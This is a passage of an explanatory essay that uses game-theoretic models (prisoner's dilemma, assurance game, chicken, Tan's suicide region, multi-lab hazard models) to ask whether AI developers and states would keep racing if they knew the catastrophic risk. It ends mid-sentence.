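# Would AI developers and states still race if all of them knew the risk?

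## The question and the games used to answer it

An AI race is a competition in which companies or states each try to build highly capable AI before their rivals do, usually with less caution than they would otherwise take. The main worry is a catastrophe, meaning an AI disaster that ruins every actor, whoever caused it. This could happen, for instance, if people lose control of a system far more capable than they are. A common explanation of why anyone would run that risk is that the racers do not see it. If that is right, developers and governments will slow down once they are shown how large the danger is.

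By late 2026 that explanation had become harder to rely on. In September of that year, as Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, who lead rival firms, soon supported the idea. Over 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter urging the US government to back a similar international effort. All of these people already knew about the risk. Yet each firm may reason that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead, and this reasoning applies even if the firm knows exactly how great the danger is.

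Would AI developers and states still race if each held accurate beliefs about the risk and knew that the others did too?

### What it means to know the risk

"Knowing the risk" can mean at least three things. The weakest is mutual knowledge, which means that each actor knows the fact. For example, the heads of two companies might each privately put the chance of catastrophe at 50% while assuming that the other dismisses the idea. Common knowledge is much stronger, because everyone knows the fact, knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the difference with a class whose students all know that the instructor will be late, though each may think she is the only one who knows. Once a student says out loud that the instructor will be late, this becomes common knowledge.

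This can change what people do. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, two people at a picnic have barbecue sauce on their faces, and nobody can see her own face. The cook announces that at least one diner is messy and that he will keep ringing a bell until the messy ones have wiped their faces. Both messy diners already know that someone is messy, because each can see the other's face. Neither moves at the first ring. Each then reasons that the other would have wiped her face if she had seen only clean ones, so there must be a second messy face, and it must be her own. Both wipe their faces at the second ring. Neither could have started this reasoning without the public announcement.

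The third thing to know is what the others want. Two states could agree exactly on the chance of catastrophe and still not know how much the other dreads it, or how much the other would give to win. Game theorists speak of complete information when the game and everyone's payoffs are common knowledge, meaning that every actor knows them, knows that the others know them, and so on. Even this strong assumption leaves room for strategic uncertainty, which is doubt about what the others will do.

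### The example race game

A payoff is a number that represents how good an outcome is for an actor. When the outcome depends on chance, the actor multiplies each possible payoff by its probability and adds up the results.

Two developers, A and B, each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to race (develop at full speed) or to pause (hold back until it is safer). Winning the race is worth 100 and losing it is worth 20. A joint pause is worth 60 to each, and catastrophe is worth 0 to both. The chance of catastrophe is $q_1$ if exactly one developer races and $q_2$ if both do. A developer that races alone wins unless catastrophe comes first, so it expects $100(1-q_1)$, and the one that paused expects $20(1-q_1)$. If both race and there is no catastrophe, each is equally likely to win 100 or get 20, which averages 60, so each expects $60(1-q_2)$. In each cell below, A's payoff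 comes first.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | $60,\ 60$ | $20(1-q_1),\ 100(1-q_1)$ |
| A races | $100(1-q_1),\ 20(1-q_1)$ | $60(1-q_2),\ 60(1-q_2)$ |

The numbers are illustrative, but it matters a good deal that they make a joint race with no risk worth exactly as much as a joint pause. Any danger therefore makes a joint race worse than a joint pause for both developers. This game does not represent the view that even the loser of an AI race would be better off than under a pause.

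Three terms are enough to analyse these games. A best reply is the action that gives an actor the best outcome, given what the other does. A dominant strategy is an action that is a best reply to whatever the other does. An equilibrium is a combination of actions from which no actor gains by changing its own action alone. As Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues note in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), the method identifies which outcomes are stable but does not predict what the other player will do.

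Which game A and B are in depends on two comparisons. If the rival pauses, racing beats pausing when $100(1-q_1)$ exceeds 60, which means $q_1$ is below 0.4. If the rival races, racing beats pausing when $60(1-q_2)$ exceeds $20(1-q_1)$, which means the chance of surviving when both race is more than a third of the chance when only one does. Each comparison can go either way, so there are four cases.

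### Four cases

In the first case, the risk is modest and a second racer adds nothing to it ($q_1 = q_2 = 0.1$). The payoffs are 90 for racing alone, 60 for a joint pause, 54 for a joint race and 18 for pausing alone.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 60, 60 | 18, 90 |
| A races | 90, 18 | 54, 54 |

Racing gives a developer a higher payoff than pausing whether the other developer pauses (90 against 60) or races (54 against 18), so racing is dominant and the joint race is the only equilibrium. Both developers would still prefer the joint pause. This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects in separate cells. Each does better by confessing whatever the other does, although both would do better if both kept silent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that the argument for confessing requires only that each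 player know its own payoffs. A's best choice is therefore the same whether or not B understands the danger. In a different game, knowing the other side's payoffs can even do harm. If racing is dominant only for B, and A would pause only if B did too, then A, knowing B's payoffs, expects B to race and races too.

Now raise both chances to 0.5. Racing alone pays 50, a joint pause 60, a joint race 30 and pausing alone 10.

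| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 60, 60 | 10, 50 |
| A races | 50, 10 | 30, 30 |

In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, each developer prefers to pause if its rival pauses and to race if its rival races. Pausing while the rival races gives up any chance of winning without changing the risk. The name "stag hunt" comes from hunters who can catch a stag only together and must otherwise settle for a rabbit each. The game has two equilibria, one where both pause and one where both race, and complete information does not determine which one occurs. A developer unsure what its rival will do may find racing safer, in which case game theorists call racing risk-dominant.

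Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, gives an example that fits this case better than the stag hunt. Two tenants share a duplex that may be built of extremely flammable material, and both like candles. Living alone, neither would light one. But if the neighbour lights candles every evening, abstaining does not save the house, so the other tenant might as well enjoy candles too. Conitzer finds it odd that anyone would end up in the equilibrium where both light candles. The best reason he can think of is that the tenants were used to lighting tiny candles, and then only big ones were for sale.

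*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay posted to the forum LessWrong in 2026, calculates how high the risk must be before the dilemma turns into an assurance game. It uses a similar game, in which the danger is the same whether one side builds or both do. The chance of catastrophe must exceed the gain from winning divided by the sum of that gain and the loss from catastrophe, both measured relative to a joint pause. In the example race game, winning brings a gain of 40 and catastrophe a loss of 60, which gives the 0.4 found above. For an actor who thinks catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 percent. How bad it is to lose to the rival matters only when responding to a rival that is already racing, so it does not affect this threshold.

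In the third case, the second racer greatly raises the risk, from $q_1 = 0.3$ to $q_2 = 0.8$. Racing alone yields 70, a joint pause 60, pausing alone 14 and a joint race 12.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 60, 60 | 14, 70 |
| A races | 70, 14 | 12, 12 |

Each developer prefers to race if the other pauses and to pause if the other races. This is the game of chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. In two of the equilibria, one developer races and the other pauses, but the payoffs don't determine which does which. If neither has a reason to yield first, the symmetric equilibrium is for each to race with a probability of five in six. The chance of catastrophe is then about 64 percent, even though both developers know all the numbers.

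The game is Chicken only if competition makes each developer's attempt more dangerous, for example by pushing both to skip tests. Two independent attempts, each with a 0.3 chance of disaster, would give a joint risk of 0.51, and at that level racing is still the best reply to racing.

Finally, let $q_1 = 0.5$ and $q_2 = 0.9$. A player's payoff is then 50 for racing alone, 60 for a joint pause, 6 for a joint race and 10 for pausing alone.

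| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 60, 60 | 10, 50 |
| A races | 50, 10 | 6, 6 |

Pausing is now the dominant strategy, meaning each developer does best to pause whatever the others do. As in the prisoner's dilemma, a developer needs to know only its own payoffs to decide, but here the best choice is to pause.

Learning the true risk can change which game the developers are playing, and whether it helps them depends on the new game. If two developers both think the risk is 0.1 and then learn that it is 0.5, they move from a game in which a joint pause cannot hold to one in which it can. If they instead both believed the risk was 0.5, had settled on a joint pause, and then learned that it was 0.1, each would start to race and end up with 54 instead of 60.

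The players' choices depend on whether they believe the damage from separate projects adds up, as well as on how large they believe the risk is. In Conitzer's own game, each player decides whether to start recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own better successors. A player who starts gains a benefit of 1 and causes expected damage $r$ to both players. If the damage from two projects adds up, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when $r$ is ¾, and pausing is the dominant choice when $r$ is 3/2. If the damage does not add up, because either every such process ends in disaster or none does, the game is a stag hunt when $r$ is 3/2. Conitzer suspects that the truth lies somewhere between these two cases, but nobody has measured where.

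Beliefs about the value of winning also matter. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, start with the payoffs that advocates of racing assume, which form a prisoner's dilemma: 4 for racing alone, 3 for joint restraint, 2 for a joint race, and 0 for lone restraint. They lower the payoff for a joint race to 1 because they think it is more dangerous than the advocates allow, but racing remains dominant. The dominance disappears only when they also lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the first to build AGI may not gain a decisive strategic advantage (a lead large enough to dominate all rivals).

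Fudenberg and Koh find a similar pattern in a richer model, where two firms adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster is possible whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety. When the hazard is low, the model's racing strategy is an equilibrium, but lasting joint restraint is not if the firms start level. At middling hazard levels both racing and restraint are equilibria, and at high levels racing is no longer an equilibrium.

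### From two actors to many

With more than two actors, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a commons dilemma, in which each actor gains by using a shared resource but all lose when everyone does so. Overfishing is the textbook case, and *Some Classic Simultaneous-Move Games* traces the problems of fisheries, rangelands and the global climate to the same structure. In an AI race, the shared resource is safety. Economists would call the risk that one actor's speed creates for others a hazard externality.

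Conitzer's payoffs extend to $n$ actors if the damage adds up. An actor that races gains 1 and does damage $r$ to every actor, including itself, so racing is dominant whenever $r$ is below 1. When all of them race, each ends up with $1 - nr$, which is worse than a universal pause once $r$ exceeds $1/n$. Two actors are therefore in a dilemma when $r$ lies between 1/2 and 1. For ten actors the range runs from 1/10 to 1, so much smaller dangers can create the dilemma. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) reaches the same kind of result for AI, with universal acceleration as the only equilibrium even though every actor, including the likely winners, would do better under coordinated restraint. In the extended game, this result holds only while $r$ is below 1. Above 1, each racer does itself more harm than good, however many others there are.

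### Three answers

Each answer to the opening question amounts to a claim about which of these games informed actors would be playing. One answer is that they would stop. Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium on superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every domain) is in each state's own interest once states see the harm from losing control as large enough relative to the prize. Another is that they would race anyway. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that when the prize goes almost entirely to the winner, even a very large shared risk does not deter them. The third is that they would stop only if they trusted one another. Katzke and Futerman take this view in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), where they describe the contest for superintelligence as a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game.

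## The case that informed actors would stop

Racing makes sense only if the prize is worth winning, and a superintelligence that nobody can control would ruin its makers along with everyone else. On this view, the racers have misjudged their own interests, and self-interest would be enough to make them stop if they understood the risk. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, doubts that AI development is clearly an arms race, because going fast is not clearly good even for whoever does it. She concedes that this is hard to get across when the companies say they are racing and are plainly going fast, but people can compete fiercely for something that will harm whoever gets it.

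### How dangerous racing has to be

In the example race game, a joint pause becomes an equilibrium once $q_1$ reaches 0.4, however a second racer would change the risk. That threshold depends on how much there is to lose, and would fall to 0.1 if a joint pause were worth 90 instead of 60 because life without superintelligence was already nearly as good as winning. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses this kind of calculation to answer Hunter Ash's argument on social media that nuclear deterrence has no counterpart in AI. Ash reasons that a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but that to those who fear superintelligence, building it and firing it are the same act. Ash adds that if a rival builds one in secret and keeps control of it, the rival has won and retaliation is impossible, and concludes that only a chance of catastrophe "well north of 50%" could hold anyone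 back. By the essay's formula, the threshold is 50 percent only for someone who thinks catastrophe is exactly as bad as winning is good, and it falls to 1 percent for someone who thinks catastrophe is 99 times as bad.

Some of the people in charge may already put the risk above their own threshold for stopping. The essay notes that Amodei and Musk have each estimated it at 10 percent or more, which is enough to justify stopping for anyone who thinks catastrophe is at least nine times as bad as winning is good. But the conclusion depends heavily on that ratio, which is a value judgment that evidence about the technology can't settle. One reader pointed out that a leader who would otherwise die of old age might see superintelligence as a chance to live more or less forever, which would make winning worth far more. Ash's secret builder also remains a problem, because the threshold applies to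 a developer that knows its rival has paused, and the essay acknowledges that verification and assurance are the hard part.

In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the American policy research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) derive a threshold of the same kind for two countries. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can substitute for human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country either develops AGI at a baseline pace or accelerates by neglecting precautions. The first to reach AGI receives $A$ and the other receives $B$. If both go at the same pace, each is equally likely to come first. If only one accelerates, the other comes first with probability $x$, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both suffer harm $c$ from misuse, loss of control and war between great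 powers.

Accelerating against a baseline rival therefore raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to $1-x$, which is worth $(0.5-x)(A-B)$. If that gain is larger than $c$, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If $c$ is larger, it is an assurance game, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. With prizes of 100 and 20, as in the example race game, and $x = 0.2$, the gain is $0.3 \times 80 = 24$. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma if $c = 10$ and an assurance game if $c = 30$.

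They also let the game run for many rounds, with each country fixed at one pace and AGI arriving in any round with some probability. Until it arrives, the countries earn returns from ordinary AI. Joint restraint can then last even when $c$ is below the threshold, if a country earns enough more in the meantime from careful development than from accelerating alone. With a shared cost of 10, accelerating alone gains a country 14 if AGI arrives. To offset that, the country has to earn about 1.6 more per round from restraint if the chance of arrival is 10 percent per round, and 14 more if it is 50 percent. Restraint therefore becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer, even if everyone's estimate of the danger stays the same.

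A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), starts with a more pessimistic model. The United States and China face a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation would bring the most growth but mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium. Root then adds destabilising "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, each of which makes the competition worse. The last addition is cumulative risks such as misuse, misalignment (AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend) and proliferation, which could create conditions for cooperation. Root claims only that this could happen, but it is consistent with the other models, in which a large enough shared danger makes restraint stable.

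### Four worlds

Roussel and colleagues add differences in strength to this picture. Their two states are a frontrunner and a laggard, and four variables describe the contest:

- The capability gap, $\Delta$, is the size of the frontrunner's lead. It is 0 at parity.
- The winner's advantage, $W$, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth $1-W$, so at $W=1$ the loser gets nothing.
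- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, $C$, falls on both states. It is measured against the value of a safe win and can exceed 1.
- Technological uncertainty, $\sigma$, determines how loosely capability is tied to victory. When it is low, a small lead almost guarantees a win.

A state that races moves faster than one that pauses to take every precaution, but its victory would carry a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, while a pausing state's victory would be safe. The 15 percent figure draws on surveys in which between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a one in ten chance of disasters on this scale. The paper acknowledges that median forecasts of extinction are closer to 5 percent, so the figure is a choice from a wide range of opinion.

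Each state has two thresholds for $C$. Above the lower one (at parity), it will pause if its rival pauses, and above the higher one, it will pause even if its rival races. The thresholds the two states have passed determine which of four "worlds" they are in. The last column gives the values for evenly matched states with $W = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| World | Condition | Stable outcome | At parity |
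|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | $C$ is too low to sustain a joint pause or to make either state pause against a racer | Both race | $C$ below 1.6 |
| Trust | Each state pauses if the other pauses and races if the other races | Both pause, or both race | $C$ from 1.6 to 8.9 |
| Safe Harmony | $C$ is so high that racing no longer pays | Both pause | $C$ above 8.9 |
| Subversion | The frontrunner pauses even against a racer, and the laggard races even against a pauser | The laggard races alone | Does not occur |

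Winning is worth $W=1$ and a safe loss is worth 0, so at the first boundary catastrophe is 1.6 times as far below a safe loss as winning is above it. Anyone who expects a catastrophe to kill most people would probably put $C$ higher than that. Putting $C$ above 8.9 is a much stronger assumption, and in the wide range between the two boundaries the states could end up racing or not racing.

Both boundaries depend on the other variables. If the winner's advantage falls to 0.7, a joint pause becomes stable at about 0.8 and the only stable outcome at about 5.9. If the advantage stays at 1 and technological uncertainty doubles to 0.2, those thresholds are about 0.8 and 2.2. A state has less reason to cut corners if it is unsure that doing so would win the race. Better information may therefore not always lead to restraint, because in this model learning how to build superintelligence has the opposite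 effect from learning how dangerous it is.

In Subversion, shared knowledge of the risk stops only one side. Suppose the frontrunner has a 95 percent chance of winning when both states choose the same action. By racing alone, the laggard raises its chance from about 5 to 18 percent. With $C=2$, the gamble is worth taking for the laggard because it has much less to lose, while the frontrunner, still the likely winner, does better to pause whatever the laggard does.

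Roussel and colleagues believe that the perceived cost is rising. Their evidence includes a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed, and a declaration that 28 countries signed at a summit at Bletchley Park later that year. Both are good evidence of concern, but they reveal little about how governments weigh catastrophe against losing to a rival, which is the comparison the model depends on. Roussel and colleagues themselves describe the present room for a moratorium as limited.

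### What winning would bring

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that advocates of racing overestimate the value of winning. Those advocates expect whoever builds AGI first to gain a decisive strategic advantage, but coming first may not be enough for that. If AI capabilities rose through numbered levels, an actor at level 30 might well dominate one at level 15, but it's much less clear that it could dominate one at level 29.

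Long leads may also be hard to keep. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that most observers place AI companies' cybersecurity at level two or three on a five-level scale, where level five means being able to withstand the best-resourced state hackers. A rival could steal the leading model and catch up. A state that feared imminent domination might sabotage or even bomb the leader's data centres. An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, might open up a lead too fast for theft or sabotage to prevent it. But it would also make it more likely that no human stays in control, in which case nobody would hold the advantage.

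Racing also makes a safe win less likely. If development goes twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next one replaces it. Much of their work is testing for dangerous abilities or hidden goals, and a developer that would lose too much by stopping has little use for evidence that it should.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for racing alone and then, in their final table, raise the payoff for joint restraint, since cooperation could bring benefits of its own, such as shared safety research. The result is an assurance game. The payoffs only rank the outcomes, so the table illustrates their argument without adding evidence for it. They call their doubts about decisive advantage inconclusive, and a state that sees even a modest chance of being dominated may still find it intolerable.

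They also argue that racing provokes rivals to race. A government deciding whether to race often treats its rival's choice as fixed, but its own conduct may determine that choice, since racing can convince the rival that there is no alternative. The example race game leaves out this effect. In the assurance game where both risks are 0.5, if the rival's choice does not depend on what the developer does, pausing is better as long as the rival's chance of racing is below one in three. If racing would make the rival certain to race too, then racing is worth only 30, and pausing is better as long as a rival that sees restraint has less than a 60 percent chance of racing.

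This could matter even in the prisoner's dilemma with a risk of 0.1. A developer gets 54 instead of a possible 60 if it provokes a rival that would otherwise certainly have paused.

The provocation argument is strongest before a race begins. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum claimed in July 2025 that no race to AGI was yet under way, pointing to low government investment, researchers moving freely between laboratories and countries, and the many leading models that anyone could download. Racing would provoke less of a change in a rival that has since begun to race, though restraint might still persuade that rival to slow down. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether an actor should race against a rival that is certain to race regardless.

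### When stopping is possible and when it is compelled

Knowing the danger compels an actor to stop only if pausing is its best choice even against a rival that races. In the example race game, $q_1$ must be at least 0.4, and a second racer must cut the remaining chance of survival by more than two thirds. At $q_1 = 0.4$, the risk from a joint race must therefore exceed 0.8. If the two developers' attempts are independent and equally dangerous, pausing is the best choice whatever the rival does only if each attempt has more than a two in three chance of ending in catastrophe.

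If the second racer adds no risk, pausing never becomes the dominant strategy, however great the danger. If the chance of catastrophe is 99 percent whether one developer races or both do, then for a developer whose rival is racing, racing is still worth 0.6 and pausing 0.2. The danger is the same for both choices, so it doesn't change which is better. This is the main reason to think informed actors would race anyway.

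The thresholds in several of the models therefore show only that stopping is possible. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, the full cost $c$ applies as soon as one country accelerates, so a country facing an accelerating rival saves nothing by holding back. They say that in all their games a country will want to accelerate if it believes its rival will. A joint pause is the sole equilibrium in their model only if $x$ exceeds a half, which would make the slower country more likely to come first. They regard this as the reverse of how races usually work. The final table in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum has the same two equilibria, a joint pause and a joint race, as does the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe. In the basic model of the LessWrong essay, joint racing remains an equilibrium at every level of risk below certainty.

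In the Safe Harmony result, by contrast, states are compelled to stop. Yet the second racer adds very little danger there. With evenly matched states and the values used in the table, a lone racer wins 82 percent of the time, which gives a 12 percent chance of catastrophe, and a joint race raises this to 15 percent. Pausing is the better choice at very high values of $C$ because the state that pauses still has an 18 percent chance of safely building superintelligence first. That assumption is reasonable for a careful developer but strange for a country under a moratorium. If pausing meant giving up all chance of winning, the risk would be 15 percent whether or not the second state raced, and no value of $C$ would make it pause.

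In the formulas of Roussel and colleagues, taking more risk also makes a racer faster. Doubling the risk from 15 to 30 percent makes a joint pause easier to sustain, lowering the boundary from 1.6 to about 0.6. But it raises the boundary for Safe Harmony from 8.9 to about 21, because the racer becomes so fast that a careful rival has almost no chance of finishing first. Greater danger can therefore widen the range of conditions under which stopping is possible while narrowing the range under which it is compelled. Fudenberg and Koh do find that racing stops being an equilibrium when the hazard is high, but the firms in their model can respond to each other's progress.

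Evidence that each additional racer makes the situation much more dangerous would most strengthen the case. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that most of the risks are already present when only the adversary is racing, so their case for restraint depends heavily on the chance of influencing that adversary. But a second racer could also add risk if competition led both sides to skip tests that either would have run alone. The loser might also still build its own superintelligence, a possibility that Roussel and colleagues exclude from their model and recommend for future work. In the comments on the LessWrong essay, its author notes that if a loser's misaligned AI can also cause catastrophe, pausing becomes the only equilibrium above a certain level of risk. That level depends on how likely the loser's AI is to cause catastrophe.

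## The case that informed actors would still race

People who defend racing usually say "if we don't build it, they will". On this view, a developer that stops gives up its chance of winning and leaves the danger in place.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early version of this argument in 2024, and *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes him. He called hopes for an international safety treaty fanciful. He argued that governments that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also realise that economic and military dominance was at stake, and that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind". He also thought that in a close race, either side could break out of an agreement too easily for it to last.

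If he is right, the evidence that makes governments fear AI also makes them want it more. In the example race game with both risks at 0.5, a joint pause can hold because racing alone yields 50 and pausing together yields 60. If the same evidence raised the value of winning from 100 to 150, racing alone would yield 75, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again.

Donald Trump has put the argument more bluntly. Two days after the company heads called for a slowdown, he told journalists that whoever comes out ahead in AI wins, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. He also told the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins Superintelligence wins", according to *Die Welt muss Trump stoppen, eine Superintelligenz zu bauen*, an opinion piece in Berliner Zeitung. But Trump is weak evidence about informed actors, because he and his allies dismiss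 the safety concerns as overblown or self-serving, as Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. The heads of the leading AI companies are better evidence, because they describe the danger in public and keep building.

### Why the danger cancels out

The earlier example with a 99 percent risk is one case of a general rule. Suppose the rival in the example race game is racing, and a second racer adds nothing to the risk, so that $q_1 = q_2 = q$. The developer's expected payoff is then $60(1-q)$ if it races and $20(1-q)$ if it pauses. The chance of survival is the same either way, so racing is worth three times as much as pausing at every risk below certainty. The developer's choice affects its payoff only if everyone survives, and in that case racing gives it more.

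A worse catastrophe doesn't change this. If catastrophe is worth $-D$ to each developer instead of 0, racing has an expected value of $60(1-q) - qD$ and pausing has an expected value of $20(1-q) - qD$. The difference is $40(1-q)$, which does not depend on $D$.

The probability of catastrophe still matters a little. At $q = 0.9$ the advantage of racing falls to 4, so a developer that had to spend more than 4 on racing would pause.

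### The suicide region

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the finance researcher David Tan, applies this cancellation to the decision to deploy AGI. Two players each decide when to deploy, and the first to do so becomes the leader. AGI is worth $V$ and costs $I$ to deploy. With probability $\pi$ it is aligned. Otherwise both players lose $D$. The follower receives a share $S$ of the prize, which Tan takes to be close to zero. The expected payoffs are:

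$$\text{Leader: } (1-S)\pi V - (1-\pi)D - I$$

$$\text{Follower: } S\pi V - (1-\pi)D$$

Each player wants to deploy first as soon as leading is worth more than following. To find that point, Tan sets the two payoffs equal, which is called the indifference condition. The expected loss $(1-\pi)D$ appears on both sides and drops out, leaving a threshold for deployment of

$$V_P = \frac{I}{(1-2S)\pi}.$$

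Deploying is worth more than nothing only above a different threshold, which does depend on the loss:

$$V_S = \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{(1-S)\pi}.$$

Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the suicide region, where players deploy even though they expect to lose from it. For example, let $S = 0$, $I = 10$, $\pi = 0.5$ and $D = 100$. The players start deploying once AGI is worth 20, but deployment has a positive expected value only above 120. If AGI is worth 100, the leader expects $-10$ and the follower $-50$, so each would rather lead.

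If $D$ rises to 1,000, the suicide region widens to run from 20 to 1,020. The players still deploy once the value of AGI passes 20, but deployment is now a bad bet until that value reaches 1,020.

Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive, so the more destructive a war would be, the less attractive striking becomes. But a player that refrains from deploying AGI can still be ruined by its rival's AGI.

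Tan doubts that a "warning shot", a limited AI disaster, would stop the race as some people expect, because convincing everyone that $D$ is larger would not change $V_P$. He allows that a disaster could work if it were severe enough to make governments impose liability or prize-sharing. A disaster would presumably also teach people that alignment is less likely to succeed, and $V_P$ depends on that. But in the example with AGI worth 100, the players would still deploy unless $\pi$ fell below 0.1. If the prize is very large compared with the cost of deploying, even bad news about alignment's chances may have little effect on the players' decisions.

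The loss no longer cancels if a player thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. Leading then has an extra benefit of $D(\pi_{self} - \pi_{rival})$, which Tan calls the saviour premium. If a player puts its own chance of alignment at 0.6 and its rival's at 0.4, the premium is 20 when the loss $D$ is 100 and 200 when $D$ is 1,000. A player that expects a worse catastrophe therefore has more reason to go first. Tan finds this reasoning in Amodei's wish to influence the industry's safety standards and in Musk's decision to found xAI as a corrective to rivals he considered misaligned.

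The two players cannot both be right that they are the safer one. If they knew each other's true odds, the saviour premium would be negative for the less safe player. With AGI worth 100 and $D$ at 1,000, that player would do better to let its rival go first. The premium pushes both sides to race only while each believes it is the safer one, so shared knowledge would remove part of this pressure.

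### What the cancellation depends on

Tan compares leading with following and treats the rival's acceleration as the default. He says this distinguishes his model from that of Abraham and colleagues, in which countries choose whether to start racing at all. His result depends heavily on this assumption. In the numerical example, a player that deploys expects $-10$, but if neither ever deployed, both would get 0. A player would therefore also wait if it were sure that its rival would never deploy. Seen this way, the suicide region is an assurance game whose players are in the worse equilibrium.

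Permanent restraint may not be possible, which supports Tan's argument. Safety research gradually raises $\pi$, and once $\pi$ reaches 0.9 in the example, the leader expects 70 and the follower $-10$. Each player would then want to deploy just before the other. Knowing this, each would want to deploy slightly earlier still, and the same reasoning can lead them to deploy as early as $\pi = 0.1$, where both expect $-90$. To avoid this, the players must either keep holding back after deployment becomes attractive or agree in advance on how to share the prize.

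Sharing the prize would considerably reduce the incentive to rush. If the follower received 40 percent, the deployment threshold in the original example would rise from 20 to 100, and an equal split would remove the incentive entirely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's doubts about decisive strategic advantage also weaken the case for rushing, because a follower that stays close behind will probably get part of the prize.

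The other assumption is that the second mover faces the same risk whatever it does. In the example race game, if a second racer raises the risk from $q_1$ to $q_2$, racing is the best reply to racing only when

$$60(1-q_2) - 20(1-q_1) > (q_2 - q_1)D.$$

The loss from catastrophe, $D$, cancels out exactly only if the developer's own racing adds no danger. Otherwise, it counts against racing, multiplied by the risk the developer would add. If a second racer raises the risk from 0.50 to 0.55, a developer facing a racing rival does better to pause once $D$ exceeds 340. That is large compared with a prize of 100, but perhaps not to someone who takes catastrophe to mean the death of everyone.

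In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a high enough hazard rules out racing, and faster safety research also favours restraint. But when the hazard rises in proportion to capability's lead over safety, racing remains an equilibrium for some firms even if safety advances almost as fast as capability can.

### Speed, safety and the number of firms

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model a race in which the danger depends on how each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the chance of doom but slows the firm down. When the same total resources are split among more firms, spending shifts towards speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

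In the model, a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level the expected value is negative, but the firms still race. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school, that doom would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This is the cancellation argument again, except that here competition helps create the danger that no firm can escape by dropping out.

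Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on safety also changes at the critical number. UChicago Harris reports that with few competitors, the extra resources can make AGI safer, because firms can do more safety work while also developing faster. A cap on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in a concentrated industry.

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that convincingly commits to going slower can lead its rivals to slow down too, leaving all of them better off. Bueno de Mesquita adds that the model may also explain why firms ask for regulation while spending billions on development. A rule that binds every firm would relieve each of them of the pressure to cut safety. On this account, the companies' public warnings are consistent with their racing.

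### The part of the danger that each lab counts

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies these incentives. In the model, three labs go through a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Slower progress gives safety research more time before each new level of capability but exposes the labs to danger for longer. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the commercial stakes of all three.

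When one of the three labs speeds up, all three become more likely to lose their stakes, but that lab counts only its own loss. The harm to the other two is the hazard externality. Speeding up also improves the lab's chance of winning the commercial prize at its rivals' expense, an effect Gan calls the contest.

A month's delay reduces a lab's expected payoff by about 0.25 percent because the payoff arrives later, and by another 2.5 percent because its rivals become more likely to win, for a total of 2.75 percent. A delay by one lab reduces the total danger by only a third as much as a delay by all three. The lab therefore waits only if a month's delay by all three would reduce cumulative hazard (the monthly risk added up over the takeoff period) by three times 2.75, or about 8.3 percentage points. If a common rule sets the same pace for every lab, a delay doesn't change any lab's chance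 of winning, and all three labs' delays count toward reducing the hazard. A reduction of 0.25 points is then enough to justify waiting.

Under these incentives the racing labs get through the takeoff period in 18 months. The common rule that is best for the labs jointly would stretch it to 69. The catastrophe probabilities differ even more:

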